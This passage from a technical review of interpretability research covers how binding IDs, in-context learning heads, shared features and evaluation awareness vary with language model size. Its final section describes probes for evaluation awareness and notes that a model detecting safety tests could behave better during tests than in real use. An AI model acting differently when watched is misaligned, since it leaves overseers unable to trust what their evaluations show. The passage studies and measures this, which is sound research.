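Feng and Steinhardt estimated it by averaging, over 500 samples, the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first. The identities of the countries average out, which leaves the difference between the labels. Adding Δ_A(1) at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange their labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The same procedure works for the names. In the results for LLaMA-30B, accuracy counts the original pairing as correct:

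| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | .99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | .00 | .03 |
| Exchange the names' labels | .00 | .01 |
| Exchange both | .97 | .99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | .97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of .00 means the model gave the other person's city every time. Swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairing, as the additive formula predicts, and random vectors have no effect.

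The model uses similar labels in sentences about capitals and in other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding information from prompts with three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance (.30), and then added binding vectors estimated from other tasks. Vectors from prompts about who likes which food restored accuracy to .80, and vectors from prompts about coloured shapes restored it to .71, compared with .88 for vectors from the original task. In LLaMA-65B the labels also affected a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model had to work out a person's city and then find a colour that someone in that city likes. Swapping the countries' labels cut accuracy on questions about the first person from .73 to .25.

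### Do small models lack binding IDs?

To compare models of different sizes, Feng and Steinhardt used prompts with three people and shifted the labels by one place, so that the model should match each person with another's country. They found binding IDs in every "sufficiently large" Pythia and LLaMA model, and the interventions worked better in larger models. They conclude that only the larger models have the mechanism, but they do not give the parameter count at which it appears.

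Differences in training text cannot explain the trend among the Pythia models. But an intervention can redirect a model's answers only if the model can do the task. A small model that doesn't know the capital of Thailand will answer badly whether or not it has binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt also ran every model without interventions, which shows how well each one does the task but not whether a model that fails it has binding vectors. Better evidence for a change in kind would be a small model that answers well but whose answers do not follow the binding vectors when they are swapped, and Feng and Steinhardt do not identify one.

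The design of the intervention could also make a gradual change look like a new mechanism appearing. The intervention applies one average vector to every prompt, so it works only if the model adds nearly the same vector each time. A small model might label its pairs with vectors that vary from prompt to prompt. The average would then match any particular prompt poorly, and the model would seem to have no binding IDs when it had inconsistent ones. In that case, the trend would be binding IDs becoming more consistent with size, much like the truth directions that different probing methods found more consistently in LLaMA-2-70B than in the 13B model.

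The result goes against the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that findings about one sufficiently large model may carry over to others, because two unrelated model families developed the same scheme. That would help researchers who study a 30B model to understand a frontier one, but not those whose model is too small to have the scheme.

Even a large model may not use binding IDs for everything. Feng and Steinhardt also tried multiple-choice questions that listed the options first, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. LLaMA-30B could not do this task, but Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, could. They then copied activations into Tulu-13B from a prompt with the letters exchanged. Copying the activations at the end of the option word and the space after it changed nearly all of the model's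 answers, so those activations must have contained the letter itself. If the model had been using binding IDs, the activation at "Negative" would have contained the word's meaning and label 0, neither of which depends on the letter, and copying it would have made no difference.

Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The untuned LLaMA-30B failed the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether instruction tuning created direct binding or only made the model able to follow the format. This matters for interpreting Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning left the object-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B largely intact. That circuit also solves a binding problem, but the finding may not apply to tasks that a model solves with a different binding mechanism.

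### Two kinds of head for learning from examples

Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable model will often continue with "maison", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. This is called few-shot learning or in-context learning, and the model does it without any change to its parameters.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributed in-context learning to induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and makes that token more probable. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head at the next "Mrs" will promote "Dalloway". Simple copying would not produce "maison", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues later found that the outputs of certain heads,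 called function vector heads, encode the task itself. Adding this encoding, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four from the older GPT-2 family, and LLaMA-2-7B. They scored every head for each behaviour.

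For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that came after its first occurrence. The score adds up that attention:

$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$

Here r'_i is the i-th token of the repeat, r_{i+1} is the token that followed its first occurrence, and a is the weight the head places on r_{i+1}. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over 1,000 random sequences and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot score well by using common word pairings.

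The function vector score involves an intervention. Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples of a task and shuffled the answers, so that "sea" might go with "chien". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much this helped:

$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā_t is the head's average output on task t, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to the right answer y. If replacing a head's output raises that probability from .05 to .15, the head scores .10.

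Yin and Steinhardt classed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function vector scores as function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. An experiment that removes many of the heads with the highest induction scores will therefore remove some function vector heads too.

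### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with an average over the task data. This removes what a head contributes to a particular prompt without feeding later layers values they would never normally receive. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, including four of Feng and Steinhardt's binding tasks. They scored the heads mostly on separate tasks.

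In this simple form of the experiment, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found. Removing function vector heads reduced it even more. The two effects became more similar as more heads were removed, because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

They then repeated the experiment, but skipped induction heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, and function vector heads that were also in the top 2% for induction. In models of more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap between the two widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

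The results from the larger models are what we would expect if function vector heads have taken over from induction heads. The evidence from Pythia-70M is weaker. That model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, while the top 2% of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads is about 20. Excluding the top 2% therefore separates the two kinds of head much less thoroughly in the small model. Its function vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function vector heads to emerge. If so, the similar effects in Pythia-70M come from induction heads and from heads that score only weakly as function vector heads.

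Induction scores were roughly the same in all the models, so the larger ones still have induction heads but do not depend on them for these tasks. Function vector scores showed no clear trend with size. They were highest in the 1B and 1.4B Pythia models and low in LLaMA-2-7B. Yin and Steinhardt point out that the 1B and 1.4B models have unusually wide heads, with 256 and 128 dimensions respectively, compared with 64 to 80 in models with similar parameter counts. Pythia-2.8B, whose heads have only 80 dimensions, was the one model in which adding function vectors failed to restore most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples. Width cannot be the whole explanation, because the heads in LLaMA-2-7B also have 128 dimensions. But these exceptions suggest that a model's shape affects how strong its function vector heads become.

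### Why Olsson and colleagues reached a different answer

Olsson and colleagues did not measure whether models could learn tasks from examples. They measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text when it has more of it to go on. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

$D = \ell_{50} - \ell_{500}$

The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. ℓ₅₀ is the average loss at the 50th token of a passage, and ℓ₅₀₀ is the average loss at the 500th. A model that makes good use of the extra 450 tokens will have a large D.

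Yin and Steinhardt's result reverses when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Which heads seem responsible for "in-context learning" in the same models therefore depends on how the term is defined.

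A later experiment helps explain the reversal. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed 9% of the heads from a standard 3B model and measured the damage at each position in a text. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the damage then stayed about the same, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. D is the difference between the losses at two positions, so equal damage at both cancels out. If removing some heads raised the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, D would not change. A small effect on D is therefore weak evidence that a group of heads doesn't matter.

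The two measures can also move in opposite directions. As Kapl and colleagues trained their 3B models, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference fell. The models got better at predicting later tokens, but they improved even more on early ones.

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the disagreement with earlier work. Another reason is that earlier studies did not separate induction heads from function vector heads, and so credited induction heads with some of the function vector heads' effects. The last reason is model size. Olsson and colleagues first linked induction heads to the token-loss difference in attention-only models of one to three layers. In those models, induction heads formed at the same time as the measure improved, and removing them made it worse. The newer work does not contradict this result, but it does contradict generalizing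 it to few-shot learning in models with billions of parameters. Much research on fine-tuning relies on the same kind of generalization.

### Induction heads that turn into function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads in seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, which is also when Trott found previous-token heads forming. Function vector heads appeared much later, around step 16,000, and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

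Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high induction scores, comparable to those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

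Yin and Steinhardt also considered that these heads may keep doing induction but combine it with other jobs, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. The ablations count against this, because function vector heads without high induction scores are still important for few-shot accuracy, so the useful part does not seem to be a mixture of the two. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores during training, which the replacement account does not explain. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time that induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads did, so induction may have produced the early gains. Removing induction heads during training would test whether function vector heads depend on them to form, but they left that to future work.

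Because the change happens during training, differences between a small and a large model may partly reflect how far each has progressed. Even the Pythia models, which were trained on the same text, may not have learned from it at the same rate. Researchers who examined only an early snapshot of a large model would find many induction heads and few function vector heads, and could easily mistake induction heads for the permanent mechanism.

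### What function vector heads compute in a 70B model

A function vector score shows that a head conveys a task, but not how the head works out what the task is. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) partly explain this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a 70B Llama 3 model sequences of random tokens that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "lamp river lamp" and "seven coat seven", for example, the model should complete "green fork" with "green". Given two examples, the model completed 95% of the sequences correctly. It could not have relied on familiar associations, because the tokens were arbitrary.

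Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads detect which tokens in an example match, and represent each token by its role, A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles, predicting that the next token should be another A.
- In later layers, retrieval heads look up which token has role A in the current example and output it.

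To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same token had role A in one and role B in the other. Swapping activations between these prompts changed the model's answer as predicted, in early layers at the end of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. They also removed heads one by one, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about which token was involved, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

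The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the function vector heads. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores correlated at .82 with function vector scores, but only at .13 with ordinary induction scores. So at least for this task, function vector heads convey the next step in an abstract pattern.

It is harder to say whether this mechanism depends on size. Yang and colleagues looked for it in 13 models and found it in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but their results for GPT-2 were ambiguous. According to their slides, the GPT-2 models often failed the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 is a much older family, and its largest model has 1.6 billion parameters, so the difference could be due to size, training data or design. A better test would compare models of different sizes within one family, using only models that can do the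 task.

Yin and Steinhardt found working function vectors in the GPT-2 models, which suggests that a small model can have function vector heads without the symbol abstraction heads that supply them with roles in a larger model. Heads with the same name and similar scores could then function differently in the two models, so findings about them might not transfer.

### Same size, different reliance on induction

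Kapl and colleagues held size fixed and changed how the model acquired its layers. Their standard model had 36 layers from the start of training. A second model started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating the middle four, with the copies then training independently. A third, looped model had only 28 distinct layers but ran the same block of eight twice on every pass, which gave it 36 layers of processing. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

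When Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's main finding in models with a more recent design and different training data. But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. For predicting later tokens, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads in the standard model, but induction heads eventually overtook them in the grown and looped models.

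The grown model is the more informative of the two because it ended with the same architecture and number of parameters as the standard model, whereas the looped one had only about 2.45 billion parameters. Its history explains much of the difference. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network, which were already strong induction heads before the first duplication. Growth spread copies of them through the later layers. A mechanism typical of a small model thus became more prominent in a large one because the large model was grown from a small one. This did not make the model worse at using examples, since it scored about 7 percentage points above the standard one on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

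Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They trained each kind of model several times in a smaller experiment, in which transformers learned to label handwritten characters. Each character always had the same label, so a model could either memorise the labels or read them from examples in the prompt. All the models first learned to use the examples, then used them less as they memorised more labels. After long training, a standard 12-layer model had lost more of its ability to learn from examples than the grown and looped models. The standard four-layer model from which the grown one started kept about as much of that ability as the grown model did, so in this experiment the deeper standard model relied less on context than the shallower one.

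## Do larger models share more of their features, with each other and across languages?

The claim that larger models share more features can mean two things. It can refer to feature universality, the degree to which separately trained models learn the same features, as when a 2B model and a 9B model both have a feature for French text. It can also refer to a single model using one feature for many inputs, such as one feature for largeness in both English and Chinese text.

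Models can share features with each other without sharing them across languages, and vice versa. For example, two models could have the same features even if each kept separate ones for English and Chinese, such as one for "large" in each language. Sharing between models, or universality, affects whether a finding about a small model carries over to a large one, while sharing across languages affects whether something a model learns in English also changes what it does in Chinese.

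### One feature for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, features for smallness and for antonyms activated a feature for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and determined the output word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified circuit diagram for every language.

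Interventions supported this interpretation. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features, which made the model answer "little" in English, also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features came from an English prompt, but the model answered in the language of each prompt. Replacing the size features with heat features made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations, but it began to work at about the same strength in all three languages. English still had a special role, because the features for largeness often promoted English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

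To see how general this was, they collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they computed

$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$

F₁ is the set of features that activate anywhere in the paragraph, and F₂ is the corresponding set for its translation. If 400 features activate on the English version and 350 on the Chinese, with 150 in common, the overlap is 150 out of 600 distinct features, or 0.25. Some features activate on almost any text, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

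Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion was more than twice as high. The difference between the models was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Common word fragments could explain some of the overlap between English and French, but Chinese shares no alphabet with either, so the larger model's additional sharing probably reflects meaning more than spelling.

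This comparison is between two models that also differ in capability, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of better training. A model that performs poorly in Chinese has few Chinese features to share, whatever its size. Anthropic describes the result as shared circuitry increasing with scale, but the overlap measure counts active features, not the connections between them. The interventions showing that shared features have a causal role were done on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

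The features also depend on the tool used to extract them. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a model's MLP layers with a dictionary of 30 million features. If a dictionary happened to split the concept of largeness into an English feature and a Chinese one, the measured overlap between the languages would fall without any change in the model. This problem is more serious when matching features between two models.

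### Matching features between two models

Separately trained models have no common list of features, so researchers comparing them first have to work out which features correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and recorded how strongly each feature activated at each token. They then paired every feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

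Many of these pairs were poor matches, so Lan and colleagues discarded features that activated mainly on punctuation, spaces or other formatting, and pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword. They also discarded cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They next asked whether the surviving features were arranged alike in the two models. Each feature has a direction in its model's residual stream, but the two residual streams have different coordinates and often different widths, so the directions cannot be compared one by one. Lan and colleagues used two measures that get round this:

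- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for combinations of coordinates in one model that line up with combinations in the other, and averages how well the best ones correlate.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. It computes $D_{ij} = \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$ for every two features i and j, where w is a feature's direction, and then correlates the rankings of these distances in the two models. A high score means that if "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "anger" in one model, the same tends to be true in the other.

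Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was .70, against a baseline of .009 for shuffled feature pairs. RSA was .195, against about .0004. The matched features therefore share a good deal of structure, but their relative distances agree only weakly. Middle layers matched best, both between the Gemma models and between the 70M and 160M Pythia models.

Some groups of concepts matched particularly well. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, emotion features had an SVCCA score of .83 and country features had .72, with shuffled scores of about .15. But between the first- and second-generation Gemma 2B models, country features scored .39 against a shuffled score of .17, which wasn't statistically significant. That group had only 21 features, so the result doesn't show that the two generations represent countries differently.

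These comparisons show that models of different sizes can have similar features. Lan and colleagues compared isolated pairs of models from different families, using different dictionaries, so the results don't show whether similarity rises or falls with size. The scores also describe only the features that remained after filtering. The features filtered out may be ones that one model lacks, or ones that both models have but one autoencoder missed.

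### How the dictionary can create or hide a trend

Lan and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on the same model, or on models that should be very similar. Their SVCCA scores don't follow differences in size:

| Comparison | SVCCA |
|---|---|
| Two autoencoders with different random seeds, same one-layer model | .94 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | .84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, layers 11 and 21 | .70 |
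| Two autoencoders with different random seeds, same layers of Pythia-70M | .38 on average |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | .3 |

Two dictionaries of the same Pythia model agreed less than dictionaries of a 2B and a 9B Gemma model did. The two Llama models are the same size as each other but matched less well than the Gemma models. The Llama autoencoders differed in design and width (65,536 features against 32,768), and the comparison used a late layer.

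Measured universality also depends on how well the autoencoders are trained. The autoencoders in the Pythia-70M seed test were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones that Lan and colleagues used elsewhere for Pythia. Only 2–4% of feature pairs survived filtering with the briefly trained autoencoders, against 20–30% with the public ones. If autoencoders for larger models are trained less well because they cost more to train, universality will seem to fall with model size.

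Dictionary size can distort a comparison between models in either direction. A large dictionary often divides a broad feature into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a small and a large model both represent words in capital letters. With small dictionaries, each model has one such feature, and the two match. If the large model then gets a bigger dictionary, it may have separate features for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Each activates on only some of the text that activates the small model's feature, so the match gets worse although neither model has changed.

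Giving both models dictionaries of the same size doesn't solve this. Lan and colleagues used 16,384 features for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. If the larger model represents many rare concepts that the smaller one lacks, a dictionary of that size may leave them out and keep the common ones that both models have, which would hide a real difference. Lan and colleagues varied dictionary size in Pythia and found no clear trend, but they used the briefly trained autoencoders and did not check for splitting.

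Building the dictionary differently changes the result considerably. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. It aligned the models' tokens so that each training example covered the same piece of text in all four. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but the same set of features had to be active for all of them. Half the time that set was selected using all four models together, and half the time using just one.

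The correlation between models' feature activations was 1.8 times as high for the shared features as for features from separately trained autoencoders that were matched afterwards. The shared dictionary still explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as dedicated dictionaries did. Both comparisons used the same models, so the low similarity in the usual comparison came largely from training the dictionaries separately.

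The shared dictionary could also exaggerate similarity, since its training rewards agreement between models. Ognev and colleagues tested this by training the dictionary on three models, freezing it, and fitting only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's activations correlated with the others' as highly as when it was included from the start (.785 in both cases). This makes it less likely that joint training caused the agreement, although the new encoder was still trained to fit the existing features.

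The models didn't necessarily use the features in the same way. Measures of how well each feature represented its input and affected the output correlated only moderately between models, at .52 and .48. Ognev and colleagues also saw some splitting, with two separate features for the word "United". Their result shows that measured universality depends heavily on the method. They did not test larger models, so how universality changes with size remains open.

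*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two even within one family. It counted features that respond to a single token, which are among the simplest a dictionary can contain. Their share fell from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, as one would expect if larger models represent more abstract properties. But the autoencoders it examined for Llama models of about 8 billion parameters had almost no such features. Both the models and the autoencoders came from different families than the Gemma ones, so either could explain the gap.

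### Features that gain a neuron, split or stay the same

Researchers can avoid the dictionary problem by choosing features in advance and looking for them in a model's neurons, the individual units of its MLP layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and a person's occupation.

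Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can use only k neurons, and reduced k step by step from 256 to 1. If a probe that uses one neuron does almost as well as one that uses 256, a single neuron carries most of the information. If accuracy drops sharply at small k, the feature is spread over many neurons. They scored each probe on text it had not been trained on and reported results from the best layer of each model.

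On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, so fewer neurons were enough to detect them. But individual features followed different patterns:

- Some gained a dedicated neuron. Facts about people, such as their occupation, had single neurons only in sufficiently large models.
- Some may have split. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for the different reasons a word might be capitalised. A probe for the broad feature would then need more neurons in the larger model. They offer this example as a possible explanation, not as a split they had measured.
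- Some stayed much the same. Models of every size spread compound words such as "social security" over several neurons to a similar degree. Each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but their combined activation identified the right one.

There were exceptions to the average too. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models were the sparsest.

Chance matches probably don't explain the whole pattern, though they are more likely in larger models because the probes have more neurons to choose from. Probes for compound words and parts of speech had the extra neurons too, but their results did not improve.

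Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern with an existing hypothesis that models learn features roughly in order of how much they improve predictions. Even a small model learns common, useful features such as parts of speech, while larger models also learn many rare ones. If so, a small and a large model would share the common features, and two large models could also share rare features that the small one never learned.

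A shared feature can still matter much more in one model than in another. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activated almost exclusively on French text. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. A method that matches features by when they activate would classify the neurons in both models as French neurons and miss this difference. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one has 12,000, so other neurons in the larger model may perform much of the same function.

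### Do larger models arrange inputs more alike?

Some researchers compare models without identifying any features. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence was that as language and vision models grow, the distances between inputs in one model's representations increasingly match those in another's. For example, a language model might place the captions of two dog photographs close together and the caption of a train photograph further away, and a vision model might arrange the photographs the same way.

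Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such comparisons even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is their width. For two models whose activations are independent random noise with unit variance, the expected size of the measured relationship is

$E\left[\lVert \tilde{C} \rVert_F^2\right] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$

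C̃ is the matrix of covariances between the two models' activations, d_x and d_y are their widths, and n is the number of inputs. The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate is slightly off, and wider models have more of these errors to add up. After normalisation, the chance score of measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, grows roughly with d/n, where d is model width. With 1,000 inputs, d/n is about 0.5 for Pythia-70M and 5 for Pythia-12B.

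Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 6-layer models have 36 layer pairs to compare, while two 36-layer models have 1,296. Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of layer pairs, so the upper limit on inflation is about 40% higher for the deeper models in this example.

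To correct for both effects, they shuffled how inputs were matched between the two models and recomputed the score, many times over. They counted a similarity only if it exceeded what shuffled data normally produced. When a comparison used the best layer pair, they also took the best pair from each shuffled run.

After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Models still shared more nearest neighbours than expected by chance, but the distances between those neighbours matched no better than chance. With n inputs, two models would share on average k/(n−1) of their k nearest neighbours by chance, regardless of width. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also reports that, after correction, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, while most of the growth in CKA disappears.

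Lan and colleagues ran a similar check on their feature comparisons by shuffling the pairs. The Gemma models scored .70, compared with .009 for the shuffled pairs, so width alone cannot explain the result. Choosing the best of many layer pairs is also unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Even agreement about neighbours depends on how it is measured. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another reply to Huh and colleagues, finds that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs, and interprets this as a sign that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the collapse at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten nearest captions out of a million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so agreeing on them requires much finer distinctions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity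 depends on the inputs as well as the models, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. For example, two models could both group captions about dogs together, one because of what the captions describe and the other because they use similar words. Only interventions could show whether the same feature changes both models' outputs in the same way.

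### What changes with size

The evidence that size changes which features models share is stronger than the evidence that it changes how many they share. Gurnee and colleagues found simple linguistic features in models of all sizes, but dedicated neurons for facts only in larger ones. The growing agreement about nearest neighbours suggests that larger models become more alike in some respects, but it doesn't show which features are responsible. In Anthropic's comparison, sharing across languages increased with size, but this was sharing within a single model, so it isn't evidence that different models have the same features.

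As models grow, they may become more like other large models and less like small ones. Binding IDs would fit this pattern, since Feng and Steinhardt found them in sufficiently large models from two families. If the pattern holds, a high similarity score between two frontier models would be weak evidence that either resembles a 1B model.

For a stricter test, researchers could train several autoencoders with different seeds on each Pythia model, using the same text throughout. The agreement between autoencoders trained on the same model would show how high a score the method can reach at that size. Researchers could then compare the scores between models of different sizes with that ceiling, repeat the matching with larger and smaller dictionaries, and intervene on the matched features to see whether they have the same effects.

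## Does the same work move to different layers in larger models?

There is some reason to expect a small and a large model with the same feature to compute it at the same relative depth, though they may not. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

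Two studies from 2026 report that the same work moves to different layers in larger models. In the first, the layer where a probe best separates tests from real use jumps from the end of the network to the start as Qwen 2.5 models grow. In the second, the attention head that matters most for recalling facts and tracking names moves to the first layer. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the first probably reflects the words in the prompts and the second could come from damaging a layer that the model needs for nearly everything.

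### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

In these studies, evaluation awareness means information inside a model that distinguishes tests from real use. A model that can detect a safety test could behave better during the test than afterwards.

Most work on how evaluation awareness varies with model size uses a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from about 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the question is whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the prompt ends with the letter for "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. At each layer l, the probe direction v_l is the difference between the average activations for the two versions, as in a mass-mean probe, scaled to length 1.

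To score a new prompt of n tokens, the method projects every token's activation x onto this direction and takes the average:

$s_l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} v_l \cdot x_{l,t}$

Researchers then compute these scores for 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as real use. They calculate the AUROC at every layer and report the highest value.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law, with the AUROC's distance from 0.5 growing as a fixed power of model size. The correlation with size was 0.60, which leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Gemma 3 contributed five sizes, but most other families contributed only one or two.

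They also left Qwen out of the main analysis, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. The Qwen models also failed to follow the trend, so leaving them out made the trend look stronger. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) later checked whether Qwen models had memorised the 400 prompts and found no sign of it.

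Manek ran the same kind of probe on 11 models, with more sizes per family. Relative depth here is the number of the best layer divided by the number of layers:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
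| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

As model size increases, probe quality goes up and down in Qwen 2.5 and only falls in Gemma 2, so neither family follows the power law. A 1B model has the highest score in the table.

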